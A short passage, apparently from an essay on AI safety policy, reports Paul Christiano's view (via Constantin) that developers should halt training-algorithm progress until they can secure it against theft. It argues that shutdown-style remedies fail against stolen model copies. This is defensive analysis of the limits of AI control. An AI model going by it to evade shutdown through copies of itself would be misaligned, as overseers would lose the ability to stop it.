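Christiano wants developers to go further and stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. According to Constantin, he estimates that fixing their security would take at least several months and acknowledges that few people share his view. His argument is relevant to every remedy that relies on withdrawing resources, because a developer can close its own accounts and switch off its own machines, but not those of somebody running a stolen copy of its model.
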